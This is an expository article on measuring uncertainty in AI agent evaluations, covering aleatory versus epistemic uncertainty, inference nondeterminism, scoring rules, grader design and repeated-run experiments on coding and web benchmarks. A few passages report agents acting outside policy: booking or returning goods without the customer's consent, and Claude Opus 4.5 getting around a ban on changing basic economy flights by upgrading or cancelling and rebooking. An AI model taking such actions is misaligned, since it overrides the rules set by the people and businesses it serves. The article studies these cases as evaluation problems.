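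Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms "aleatory" and "epistemic" convey a rough intention and remain useful in training, for example in choosing which data to label next. They don't want to abolish the terms, but they ask researchers to state exactly what they mean by each one and what they intend to use the estimate for.

### An experiment with image classifiers

Much of the evidence that the two kinds are hard to separate in practice comes from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), in which Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh reimplemented 19 methods of estimating uncertainty and tested them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the smaller CIFAR-10. Kirchhof is also the first author of the position paper.

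Twelve of the methods produce a range of predictions for each image. A deep ensemble, for instance, trains several networks separately and compares their predictions. The entropy formula splits the total uncertainty about an image into an aleatoric part, the average entropy of the predictions, and an epistemic part, their disagreement. If the split worked, a blurred photograph of a common animal might score high on the aleatoric part and low on the epistemic part, and a clear photograph of something unfamiliar might do the reverse.

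Mucsányi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the estimates of aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order. On ImageNet it was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods (Kirchhof and colleagues give the range as 0.8 to 0.999). On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. If the two estimates rank images almost identically, a user can't use them to decide whether to collect more data or accept the noise.

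Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image lies from the training data, and an ordinary classifier's own uncertainty. The Mahalanobis method was the best at detecting corrupted images, but it had been trained on corruptions of the same severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next level.

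Later work has challenged the interpretation. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) summarises a theorem by de Jong and colleagues: if noisy images are also hard to learn, accurate estimates of the two kinds must be highly correlated. In that case, a high correlation alone does not prove failure. But the theorem does not establish that accurate estimates on ImageNet would have correlations as high as 0.78 to 0.99. The 0.45 figure isn't decisive either, because it uses disagreement among human annotators to measure true ambiguity, and noise in that measure would tend to make the unavoidable correlation look smaller than it is.

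A direct test would compare the estimates with the right answers. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) argues that epistemic uncertainty has no right answers, because ignorance is not a property of the data. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), Wizgall, Tirpitz, Mucsányi and colleagues get around this by building 13 partly synthetic datasets for which they can calculate what an ideal learner should believe. They still have to choose a definition first, and they note that none is universally accepted. Success on artificial data also may not carry over to real data. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cites a study of image segmentation by Kahl and colleagues in which methods that separated the two kinds in simulated data did not consistently do so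 in real data.

### Starting from the decision

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) propose giving up the two categories. They think researchers use the two words for too many different quantities, and they start instead from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong.

Let z be the unknown, a the action and ℓ(a, z) the loss from taking action a when the truth is z. The decision-maker chooses the action with the lowest expected loss, given current beliefs. That lowest expected loss is the measure of uncertainty:

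h = minimum over a of E[ℓ(a, z)]

If the action is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, the best guess is the mean and h is the variance. If the action is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true outcome, h is the entropy. People with different decisions to make should therefore measure uncertainty differently.

The next step is to ask how much new data would help. The expected uncertainty reduction from m more observations is

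EUR(m) = h now − E[h after m more observations]

As m grows without limit, this becomes the reducible part of the uncertainty, and the rest is irreducible. The split depends on the loss, how the decision-maker learns from data, and which data they collect.

The flight-booking agent shows how much the decision matters. Suppose an evaluator with a flat prior has seen the agent pass six of ten runs and plans ten more.

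| What the evaluator has to guess (squared-error loss) | Uncertainty now | Expected after ten more runs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's success probability | 0.0187 | 0.0102 | 45% |
| Whether the next booking succeeds | 0.2431 | 0.2346 | 3.5% |

The ten runs reduce the uncertainty by 0.0085 in both rows. That is nearly half the uncertainty for someone deciding whether the agent is good enough, but almost none of a traveller's uncertainty about tonight's booking.

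The choice of data matters as much. If the grader accepts only one stored flight, checking the four rejected bookings by hand could reduce the uncertainty about valid bookings far more than ten more runs would.

This approach also explains the dispute over θ = 0 and θ = 1. Under squared-error loss, the uncertainty about θ is 0.25 when only those two values remain, and one observation removes all of it. When every θ is equally likely, the uncertainty is 0.083, and one observation is expected to leave 0.056. The learner with two hypotheses has more expected loss to remove and needs far fewer observations to remove it. Each school's definition captures one of these facts, and a decision-maker needs both.

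Bickford Smith and colleagues advise against relying on the split in practice, since nobody has unlimited data. They prefer to estimate the reduction in uncertainty from an amount of data that someone could collect, which is also what an evaluator needs to know when planning further tests. They treat the entropy formula's "epistemic" term as a rough estimate of the reduction that unlimited data would bring. In their simple simulations, this estimate was often far off when data were scarce, and they suggest that the inaccuracy may explain the correlations Mucsányi and colleagues found.

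The older terms can still have an exact meaning within this framework. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the expected loss that remains once the predictor knows the true θ, and epistemic uncertainty as the loss this knowledge would remove. For an agent with success probability ρ and squared-error loss, the aleatoric uncertainty is ρ(1−ρ), the variance of a single run's outcome.

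### What an evaluator can observe

A classifier usually learns from photographs that have one label each. To estimate how much people would disagree about a particular photograph, it has to extrapolate from other photographs, so any weakness in what it has learned affects its estimates of both aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. An evaluator of an agent, however, can reset the flight search and run the agent again. The spread of outcomes then measures the aleatory uncertainty directly, and the formula for repeated runs separates it from the uncertainty caused by having few runs.

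The evaluator can even check the method, by seeing whether intervals calculated from ten runs usually contain the pass rate over several thousand.

The two kinds of uncertainty remain partly linked when there are few runs, because uncertainty about ρ also means uncertainty about how much chance is involved. After six passes in ten runs, the 95% interval for ρ is 0.31 to 0.83, so ρ(1−ρ) could be between about 0.14 and 0.25. More runs narrow both ranges.

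Structural engineers defend the separation on similar grounds. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, describe aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer, and warn that mixing the two can bias an analysis. One of the methods they recommend has an inner layer for the random loads on a building and an outer layer for uncertainty about how those loads are distributed. The evaluator's model has the same form, with the outcomes of runs in the inner layer and beliefs about ρ in the outer layer.

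Engineers cannot choose the wind, however, while evaluators do choose much of what varies between runs of an agent.

### Removing the variation at temperature 0

In early 2025, an evaluator might reasonably have described as irreducible the variation in a model's output that remains at temperature 0. The usual explanation was that a graphics processor does many calculations at once, they finish in an unpredictable order, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

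Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, showed that this explanation was incomplete. Multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result every time. The main cause of the nondeterminism was the way servers combine requests.

1. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
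2. The programs that do the arithmetic split up their sums differently for different batch sizes.
3. A different split means different rounding, which can tip the choice between two nearly tied tokens.

Someone who knew the whole batch could predict the output exactly, but a user who cannot see the other requests sees random variation. Whether the output is a matter of chance therefore depends on what the observer knows, much as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen would expect.

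The lab fixed this by rewriting the arithmetic so that it splits sums in the same way whatever the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 distinct outputs in 1,000 runs before the change and one afterwards. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, then added a mode that uses this method, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. In one of their tests, 50 trials gave as many as 18 different outputs without the new mode and always one with it. They also let users set a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of "random" draws. The same seed and input then produce the same text even at temperatures above 0, so an evaluator can also eliminate variation from deliberate sampling.

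Making output repeatable slowed generation considerably at first. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 61.5% for the original version, and recommended the repeatable mode mainly for debugging. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output could cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%. By November 2026, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had reduced the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal.

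Outputs can also vary without batching. *BlockLock* (2026) describes variation in a test that processed one fixed prompt at a time. It traces the variation to a routine that the software had selected automatically, but not to a particular operation within that routine. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also change the output. An evaluator who wants identical runs therefore has to count the hardware and serving software as part of "the same agent."

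What counts as chance depends on how much of this the evaluator holds fixed.

| What the evaluator fixes | What can still vary between runs |
|---|---|
| Model, task and software around the model | Token sampling, batching, hardware, tools, simulated user |
| The above, with temperature 0 | Batching, hardware, tools, simulated user |
| The above, with repeatable serving on fixed hardware | Tools, simulated user |
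| The above, with identical responses from tools and user | Nothing, so each task has a success probability of 0 or 1 |

Fixing more of the setup moves variance from within tasks to between them, but it does not make an agent more capable. Suppose the evaluator tests the agent that succeeds with probability 0.35 on every task, but picks a random seed for each task, keeps it, and makes everything else repeatable. The agent will now pass the same tasks every time, about 35% of them, and fail the rest. The variance of one run on a randomly chosen task is still 0.2275, but all of it now lies between tasks. Similarly, adding detail to the earthquake model changed how the uncertainty was classified without reducing the total.

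Repeating a fully fixed test adds no information, since the second run must match the first, and it can mislead. An evaluator who put the results of a thousand identical runs into the usual formula would get a standard error of zero. That is correct for this exact seed, server and set of responses, but real travellers will meet other seeds, busier servers and different search results. To estimate how often the agent will succeed for them, evaluators have to let those conditions vary as they will in use, and should report which ones they held fixed. Repeatable runs are more useful for finding out why an agent failed, because a developer can replay the failure, change one thing and see whether the result changes.

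## How to score a task that has many valid outcomes

If eleven flights are suitable but the grader lists only one as correct, more runs would not help. The evaluator has to change the standard of correctness, and the right replacement depends on the task.

Often any valid outcome will do. A software bug may have several working fixes, and a team that just wants the program to work has no reason to prefer the one stored in the benchmark. The right standard is then an acceptance set, the set of all outcomes that count as correct. In other tasks, the valid outcomes differ in quality. A $310 nonstop flight and a $390 two-stop flight both meet a $400 limit, but most travellers would prefer the nonstop, so the grader needs a quality scale as well as a minimum standard.

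Predictions have to be scored differently. If the traveller asks whether a storm will delay the flight, the best answer is a probability. The evaluator can compare the agent's probabilities with what happens over many flights, or with a reference distribution, which uses experts, users or events to assign a probability to each possible outcome. The decision-based approach in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* allows both comparisons.

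### Why an agent should not copy the experts' frequencies

Suppose A, B and C are all correct ways to complete a task, and experts choose them with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A benchmark designer asks one expert at random and stores the answer as the single reference. An agent that always gives A matches the reference half the time. An agent that copies the experts' frequencies matches it with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, the chance that two independent draws agree.

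| Agent | Average score against one random expert answer | Score with the acceptance set {A, B, C} |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 0.5 | 1 |
| Copies the experts' frequencies | 0.38 | 1 |
| Always gives C | 0.2 | 1 |

All three agents are right every time. The single reference favours whichever answer is most popular, and popularity may reflect nothing more than habit.

Copying experts is harmful when they make mistakes. If 5% of them choose an invalid answer D, an agent that gives answers in the same proportions will fail 5% of the time, while an agent that always gives A will never fail. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which discusses how models could represent a range of views, points out that a model that matches a population's answers will give common answers more often even if they are harmful. It adds that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight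 control.

Matching frequencies is the right goal when the output should resemble a population. For instance, simulated travellers used to test a booking agent should vary about as much as real ones. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) use a biased coin to distinguish this goal from two others. A model imitating text about coin tosses should output "heads" as often as it appears in the text. A model guessing the next toss should always choose the more likely side, since copying the coin's frequencies would make it less accurate. A model describing the coin should state the probability of heads.

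When the user wants a list of options, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores the list with two ratios. Coverage is the share of the accepted answers that appear in the agent's list, and validity is the share of the agent's list that is acceptable. If the accepted answers are A, B and C, an agent that offers A, B and D scores two-thirds on both. Both ratios are necessary because an agent could get full coverage by listing every answer it can generate.

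### When some valid outcomes are better than others

Now suppose the three answers are all valid but have different value to the user: 0.6 for A, 0.8 for B and 1 for C. An agent that matches the experts' frequencies scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.74 on average. One that always gives C scores 1, although most experts would have chosen something else. Matching the experts is again the wrong goal. Their frequencies also don't show how valuable each answer is, since experts may choose A because it is quick or familiar.

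An average quality score can hide failures. An agent that always delivers work worth 0.7 has the same average as one that delivers perfect work 70% of the time and worthless work otherwise. *Claw-Anything* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, reports both a graded score and a pass rate. Two open-weight models, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6-27B, had nearly the same graded score (0.59 and 0.58), but GLM-5.1 passed 31.7% of its attempts, while Qwen3.6-27B passed 22.5%.

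### Scoring stated probabilities

Now let A, B and C be events, exactly one of which will happen. On a stormy evening, the flight may arrive on time (A), arrive late (B) or not fly (C), with true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The agent states its own probabilities, and the evaluator needs a score that rewards the agent for stating the true ones.

A scoring rule assigns a loss S(p, y) when the agent states probabilities p and event y happens. Let S(p, q) be the average loss when the events follow the true probabilities q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule proper if

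S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p and q

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. Under a strictly proper rule, an agent that wants the lowest expected loss should state exactly what it believes.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is strictly proper. It is the sum of (p_k − y_k)² over all possible events, where y_k is 1 for the event that happened and 0 for the others. (Many sources on yes-or-no events use the single term (p − y)², which is half this sum.) If the agent states the true probabilities and the flight is on time, the loss is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The loss is 0.78 if the flight is late and 0.98 if it doesn't fly, so the average is 0.5 × 0.38 + 0.3 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.62. An agent that is certain the flight will be on time has a loss of 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, which averages 1.0.

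| Stated probabilities of A, B, C | Loss if A | Loss if B | Loss if C | Average loss | Excess over 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (true) | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

To see where 0.62 comes from, take one event at a time. The outcome y_k has mean q_k and variance q_k(1−q_k), so the average of (p_k − y_k)² is q_k(1−q_k) + (p_k − q_k)². Summing over the events gives

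average loss = Σ q_k(1−q_k) + Σ (p_k − q_k)²

The first sum is 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.62. It depends only on the events, and an agent that knows only their probabilities can't avoid it. The second sum is the excess, which measures how far the agent's probabilities are from the true ones. For an agent certain of A, the excess is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

The score against one random expert answer is not proper. Its average is the sum of p_k × q_k, where p_k is now how often the agent gives answer k. This average is highest when all the weight is on the most likely answer, so a grader that undervalues valid answers in this way would also reward a forecaster for false certainty. An agent that draws A, B or C with the true probabilities and then claims certainty in its draw has an average Brier loss of 1.24, which is worse than if it always claimed certainty in A. Wagner and Abend recommend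 asking the model to state its probabilities directly.

The true probabilities get the best expected score under any proper rule, but proper rules can rank wrong forecasts differently. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, gives a loss of minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the event that happened. Stating 0.5, 0.5 and 0 is better than stating 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 by the Brier score, but much worse by the logarithmic score, because the agent gave cancellation a probability of 0 and has an infinite loss if the flight is cancelled. Waghmare and Ziegel advise choosing the rule to suit the application. For example, a traveller who must reach Denver that night would want a heavy penalty for ruling out a cancellation.

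A single event is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because the agent that is certain of A beats the honest agent on half of the evenings. Over 100 independent evenings, the expected gap of 0.38 between their average losses would have a standard error of only about 0.08. The evaluator doesn't need to know the true probabilities for this comparison, because both agents face the same events and the unavoidable part of their losses cancels out.

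When agents forecast different events, one may score better because its questions were easier. ForecastBench, a leaderboard for AI forecasts, corrects for this by estimating each question's difficulty and subtracting it from the loss, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes. Since March 2026, its official measure has been the index 100 × (1 − √average score), where the score is the adjusted Brier score on yes-or-no questions. Without the adjustment, an agent that answers 50% to every question would get an index of 50.

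Some common measures of an agent's confidence are not proper scores. The measure that Oh and colleagues used on τ²-bench depends only on whether successful runs had higher stated confidence than failed ones. An agent that states 0.51 before successes and 0.49 before failures gets a perfect result, and so does one that states 0.99 and 0.98. Calibration, in contrast, depends on the stated values but can be perfect even when they don't distinguish successes from failures, as when an agent succeeds 60% of the time and states 0.6 before every run.

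Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, use a proper scoring rule to score the agent's stated chance of eventual success at every step of a run, then take a weighted average of the scores. The target at each step is how often the agent would succeed if it continued many times from that point. In a companion paper, *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, they rescaled the stated probabilities on τ²-bench, which changed the ranking measure by about 0.3 standard errors and the proper score by about 43. The proper score's sensitivity to rescaling matters if a developer wants the agent to hand over to a person whenever its chance of success falls below, say, 70%.

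### Practical methods and how they fail

Acceptance sets are usually too large to write out, so evaluators use a test instead. When outcomes vary in quality, evaluators also need a way to rank them.

| Method | Applied to the flight booking | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | Does the database hold a suitable reservation? | Overlooks harm along the way, such as booking without the traveller's consent |
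| Property test | Is the flight from Boston to Denver, on the right day, under $400? | Passes a bad flight if nobody wrote a test for what is wrong with it |
| Several references | Is the flight on a list of suitable ones? | Rejects suitable flights that are not on the list |
| Numerical tolerance | Is the total the agent quoted within a cent of the real one? | Rejects harmless rounding if too narrow and passes errors if too wide |
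| Rubric | How many points do the price, the times and the explanation earn? | Depends on the weights and on a judge who may be lenient |
| Pairwise comparison | Is this booking better than another agent's? | Picks a winner even when both bookings are bad |

Final-state checks let the agent take any route. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes how τ-bench counts a task as solved if the conversation ends with the database in a state equivalent to a target state. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that an agent could pass after returning a customer's goods without asking for confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy. On the main part of *Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated market where agents buy and sell, 99 of the 861 runs that lost points ended in the same state as a run with full marks. Whether those 99 runs failed depends on what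 the user wanted. An agent that never opened the manufacturer's records failed a user who asked for product facts backed by them, but another user might care only about the purchase.

Checking only the agent's final reply is weaker still. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which covers customer service and other business tasks, this overstated strict success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points for four systems. But adding checks on the agent's steps can cause a grader to reject valid solutions. One of *WebArena Verified*'s graders for web tasks checks for a particular network request from the browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that an agent working through a programming interface can create the required forum post without sending that request, so the grader would mark the successful attempt as a failure.

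Programming contests have long used property tests. When a problem has several correct outputs, a program called a checker or special judge tests whether a submitted output meets the requirements. Such problems are common. *CodeElo* (2025) found that 30 of 100 randomly chosen problems needed a special judge, and *CodeContests+* (2025) puts the share on the contest site Codeforces at about a quarter. *CodeContests+* used an AI agent to write the checkers. Most of the agent's errors were on problems with several solutions, and more than half of the faulty checkers rejected a correct answer.

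Property tests can also be too lenient. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and the benchmark compares each program's output with a reference program's output on random inputs. The inputs varied in value but not in shape or memory layout. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this limited variation inflated the share of programs judged correct by about 31 percentage points.

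Testing the grader is a good way to find both faults. *CodeHacker* (2026) prompts a model to construct an invalid output that a checker accepts and an unusual but valid one that it rejects. Fan and colleagues required a reference solution to pass each task and ran deliberately faulty decisions to confirm that these lost points on the intended checks.

A list of several references may still be incomplete. If a designer collects answers from three experts in the A, B and C example, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that none gives C. With ten experts, the chance is still 11%. An agent that always gives C would then score zero. In *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026), experts looked for alternative solutions to 283 science and engineering problems and, with help from a language model, found a second one for only 72. Some of the others may have no genuinely different solution, but failing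 to find one doesn't prove that.

A reference can also be a whole sequence of actions. *AgentLens* merges several passing runs into a branching diagram of known good routes, and treats two search commands with the same purpose as the same step. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones for older adults, builds a similar diagram from human demonstrations. It counts an action as valid only if the diagram contains it, so an agent that reaches the right screen by a new route fails.

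*ElderBench* also shows why tolerances are necessary. It accepts clicks within 50 pixels because two people pressing the same button rarely touch the same pixel. However, a fixed distance may be generous for a small icon and strict for a wide button. Similarly, an error of one cent is trivial in a $400 fare but not in a price of two cents per kilowatt-hour. Designers therefore have to choose between absolute and relative error. *CodeContests+* uses checkers that allow for such error in decimal answers.

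Rubrics can combine all these methods. *Claw-Anything* mixes fixed rules with judgements by a language model, and gives more weight to the final outcome than to intermediate steps because many of its tasks have several valid routes. The choice of weights doesn't always matter much. When Fan and colleagues gave every item in their rubrics equal weight, the average scores changed by at most 1.8 points and the ranking of models stayed the same.

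Model judges are a bigger worry. A summary of Microsoft's *The Universal Verifier for Agent Benchmarks* gives false-positive rates of over 45% for WebVoyager and over 22% for WebJudge, two earlier judges of web tasks. Precise instructions seem to help. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), the judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had to check whether a plan met the goal and constraints, not whether it resembled the reference plan. It agreed with human reviewers on 50 of 54 plans that were correct but different from the reference. That is encouraging, but the sample is small and, because it includes only correct plans, can't show how often the judge passes a bad one.

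Pairwise comparison suits outcomes that are hard to put on a scale, such as two well-written reports. However, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the order of the two answers affects model judges, and that these judges favour their own output and give inconsistent verdicts. Showing each pair in both orders removes the order effect on average. Comparison is a poor choice when any valid outcome will do. If judges prefer A to B in the experts' ratio of 5 to 3, an agent that always gives A beats one that always gives B 62.5% of the time, even though neither has made a mistake. Allowing ties would help only if judges declared them when both outcomes were valid.

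### The case for tasks with one checkable outcome

Many benchmark designers avoid these problems by rewriting each task until only one outcome is correct. In one retail task from *τ-bench*, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. The simulated customer's instructions add that, if only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money. Yao and colleagues refined such instructions by running an agent, reading the conversation and removing any ambiguity. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined every task with a low success rate.

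Their main argument is that simple database comparisons can then replace "subjective and noisy human judgments". The same final state always gets the same score, so differences between agents cannot come from a judge's mood or a new version of the judging model. A database comparison is cheap, and a persuasive final message doesn't affect the score. Repeated runs also become easier to interpret, because if the instructions didn't specify a payment method, the simulated customer might choose a different card each time, and a grader with one target state would count that variation as failures by the agent.

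Other benchmarks have made similar choices. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web research in Korean, includes only questions with one short answer that will not change over time. *WebArena Verified* reviewed all 812 tasks of an earlier web benchmark, clarified ambiguous instructions and required answers in a fixed format. *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests agents on old and new versions of websites, has fixed scoring rules for 229 of its 231 goals. The rules agreed with a model judge 99.87% of the time on a set of recorded runs, so a judge adds almost nothing for tasks this well specified.

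Scoring against a single target outcome can still be lenient. Some *τ-bench* tasks are deliberately impossible, and their correct outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

Designers can't always be sure that a task has only one valid outcome. Besides upgrading passengers first, Claude Opus 4.5 found a second way around τ²-bench's ban on changing basic economy flights. According to the system card, as quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, the model cancelled the flight and booked a new one, and again lost marks. Yet in an example from the original *τ-bench*, the agent should refuse to change a basic economy ticket and then propose cancelling and rebooking. The details of the two tasks may differ, but reasonable people can evidently read such a policy as either allowing or forbidding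 this workaround.

A larger problem is that the rewritten tasks no longer measure some skills agents need. *WebChoreArena* (2025) removed vague instructions because they caused graders to reject reasonable answers, though it acknowledges that agents need to handle them in real use. *τ-bench* tests whether an agent asks the right questions, since only the simulated customer knows the preferences. It doesn't test what the agent does for a customer who has no firm preference and wants a sensible choice. Some designers drop open-ended tasks altogether. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) excluded every problem that needed a special judge, and *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* excluded problems on which experts could not reach a stable consensus. Scores on the remaining tasks may not apply to the excluded ones.

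Most of the benefits of allowing only one outcome come from grading by fixed rules, and fixed rules can also accept many outcomes. Fan and colleagues score plans without a model judge by testing each one against stated constraints, so several plans can be valid. A similar grader could accept all eleven flights from Boston to Denver and give the same verdict every time, but someone would still have to define "suitable". Replacing that word in the task with "nonstop and arriving before 6 p.m." makes the booking easy to check, but the task no longer tests whether the agent can work out what would suit the traveller.

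## Experiments that run the same agent many times

In 2025 and 2026, research groups published many experiments that repeated a test with the same tasks, agent and grader. Results varied between runs in nearly all of them, but the amount of variation depended heavily on the agent and the task. Some of the most thorough experiments used models well behind the current best.

### Ten repeats of 500 software problems

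Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus tested three open-weight models in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (February 2026). Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with extra training for programming, and Devstral-2 is a much larger programming model. Each model ran in two scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results. The researchers wrote the first, a minimal scaffold called nano-agent. The second, R2E-Gym, is a fuller scaffold that DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train that model. Each model ran in each scaffold at two temperatures, zero and the model's recommended setting. Each of the twelve configurations attempted the 500 problems in SWE-Bench-Verified ten times, for 60,000 runs in all.

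The table gives the average percentage of problems solved, followed by the standard deviation across the ten repeats.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
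| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten scores for each configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For instance, DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent solved 28.8% of the problems on one repeat and 32.4% on another. A developer who tested two versions of an agent once each could easily mistake a gap of that size for an improvement.

When the temperature was set to zero, the standard deviation of the scores stayed the same or rose in all six comparisons. The increases may be due to chance, because ten repeats determine a standard deviation only to within about a quarter. DeepSWE-preview also scored 11 points lower in one scaffold and 15 points lower in the other, so an evaluator who chose temperature 0 for repeatability would have underestimated this model.

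Two runs of the same task usually diverged very early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature 0.

In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 had to change Django, a framework for building websites, so that programmers could loop directly over a "Paginator", an object that splits a long list into pages. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to search for the Paginator class and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. The first run then correctly guessed the location of the file and searched only that file, while the second searched a whole directory. The first run put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax, and it failed. The second run looked at more of the code, found the right place and passed.

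A single example can't show that the early difference caused the failure, because both runs had many later chances to go right or wrong. Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more on longer tasks, since small differences have more time to build up, but they did not test this. In their own data, DeepSWE-preview's runs in nano-agent diverged later at temperature 0, yet its scores varied just as much, which is some reason for caution about how much the timing matters.

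DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, at temperature 1.0, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In a typical set of five runs, it solved 15.5% of the problems every time, 37.4% only sometimes and 47.1% never. If every problem had carried the same 34.4% chance of success, it would have solved 88% of them at least once and only 0.5% every time. The problems therefore differed greatly in difficulty for this agent, but chance still affected the outcome on more than a third of them. Devstral-2 in nano-agent solved 27.1% of the problems only sometimes.

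### Variation between questions and between runs

In October 2025, Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of 165 GAIA questions. The table gives the accuracy, the intraclass correlation (the share of the variance that lies between questions), and the variance between runs on the same question, which can be calculated from their other results.

| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o: accuracy, correlation, run variance | GPT-5: accuracy, correlation, run variance |
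|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 53 | 22.7%, 0.561, 0.078 | 62.3%, 0.774, 0.054 |
| 2 | 86 | 23.2%, 0.662, 0.061 | 54.2%, 0.745, 0.064 |
| 3 (hardest) | 26 | 6.6%, 0.304, 0.044 | 44.2%, 0.629, 0.094 |

On level 3, GPT-5's outcomes on the same questions varied about twice as much from run to run as GPT-4o's. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GPT-5 was more consistent as well as more capable, because its correlation was twice as high. GPT-4o failed about 93% of the time, so its outcomes hardly varied, and its correlation was low mainly because nearly all the questions were too hard for it. GPT-5 could solve many questions that GPT-4o couldn't, but often not every time.

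On 50 questions from FRAMES, GPT-5 with search had the lowest correlation and GPT-4o with search the highest. The other six models had correlations between 0.617 and 0.713, even though their accuracy ranged from 34% to 68%. Differences in correlation that small could easily come from the choice of questions.

The paper recommends 8 to 16 runs per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because its estimates stop falling at about those points. Run noise causes much of the fall, so an evaluator who subtracted it might need fewer runs.

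### Fifty-two attempts at one task

Most benchmarks record only whether a run passed, but *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied a single task with a continuous score. Each agent received a working program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and could run up to 40 experiments to improve it. The researchers scored the final program on a million flights from 2006 that no agent had seen. The score, AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the starting program scored 0.7148.

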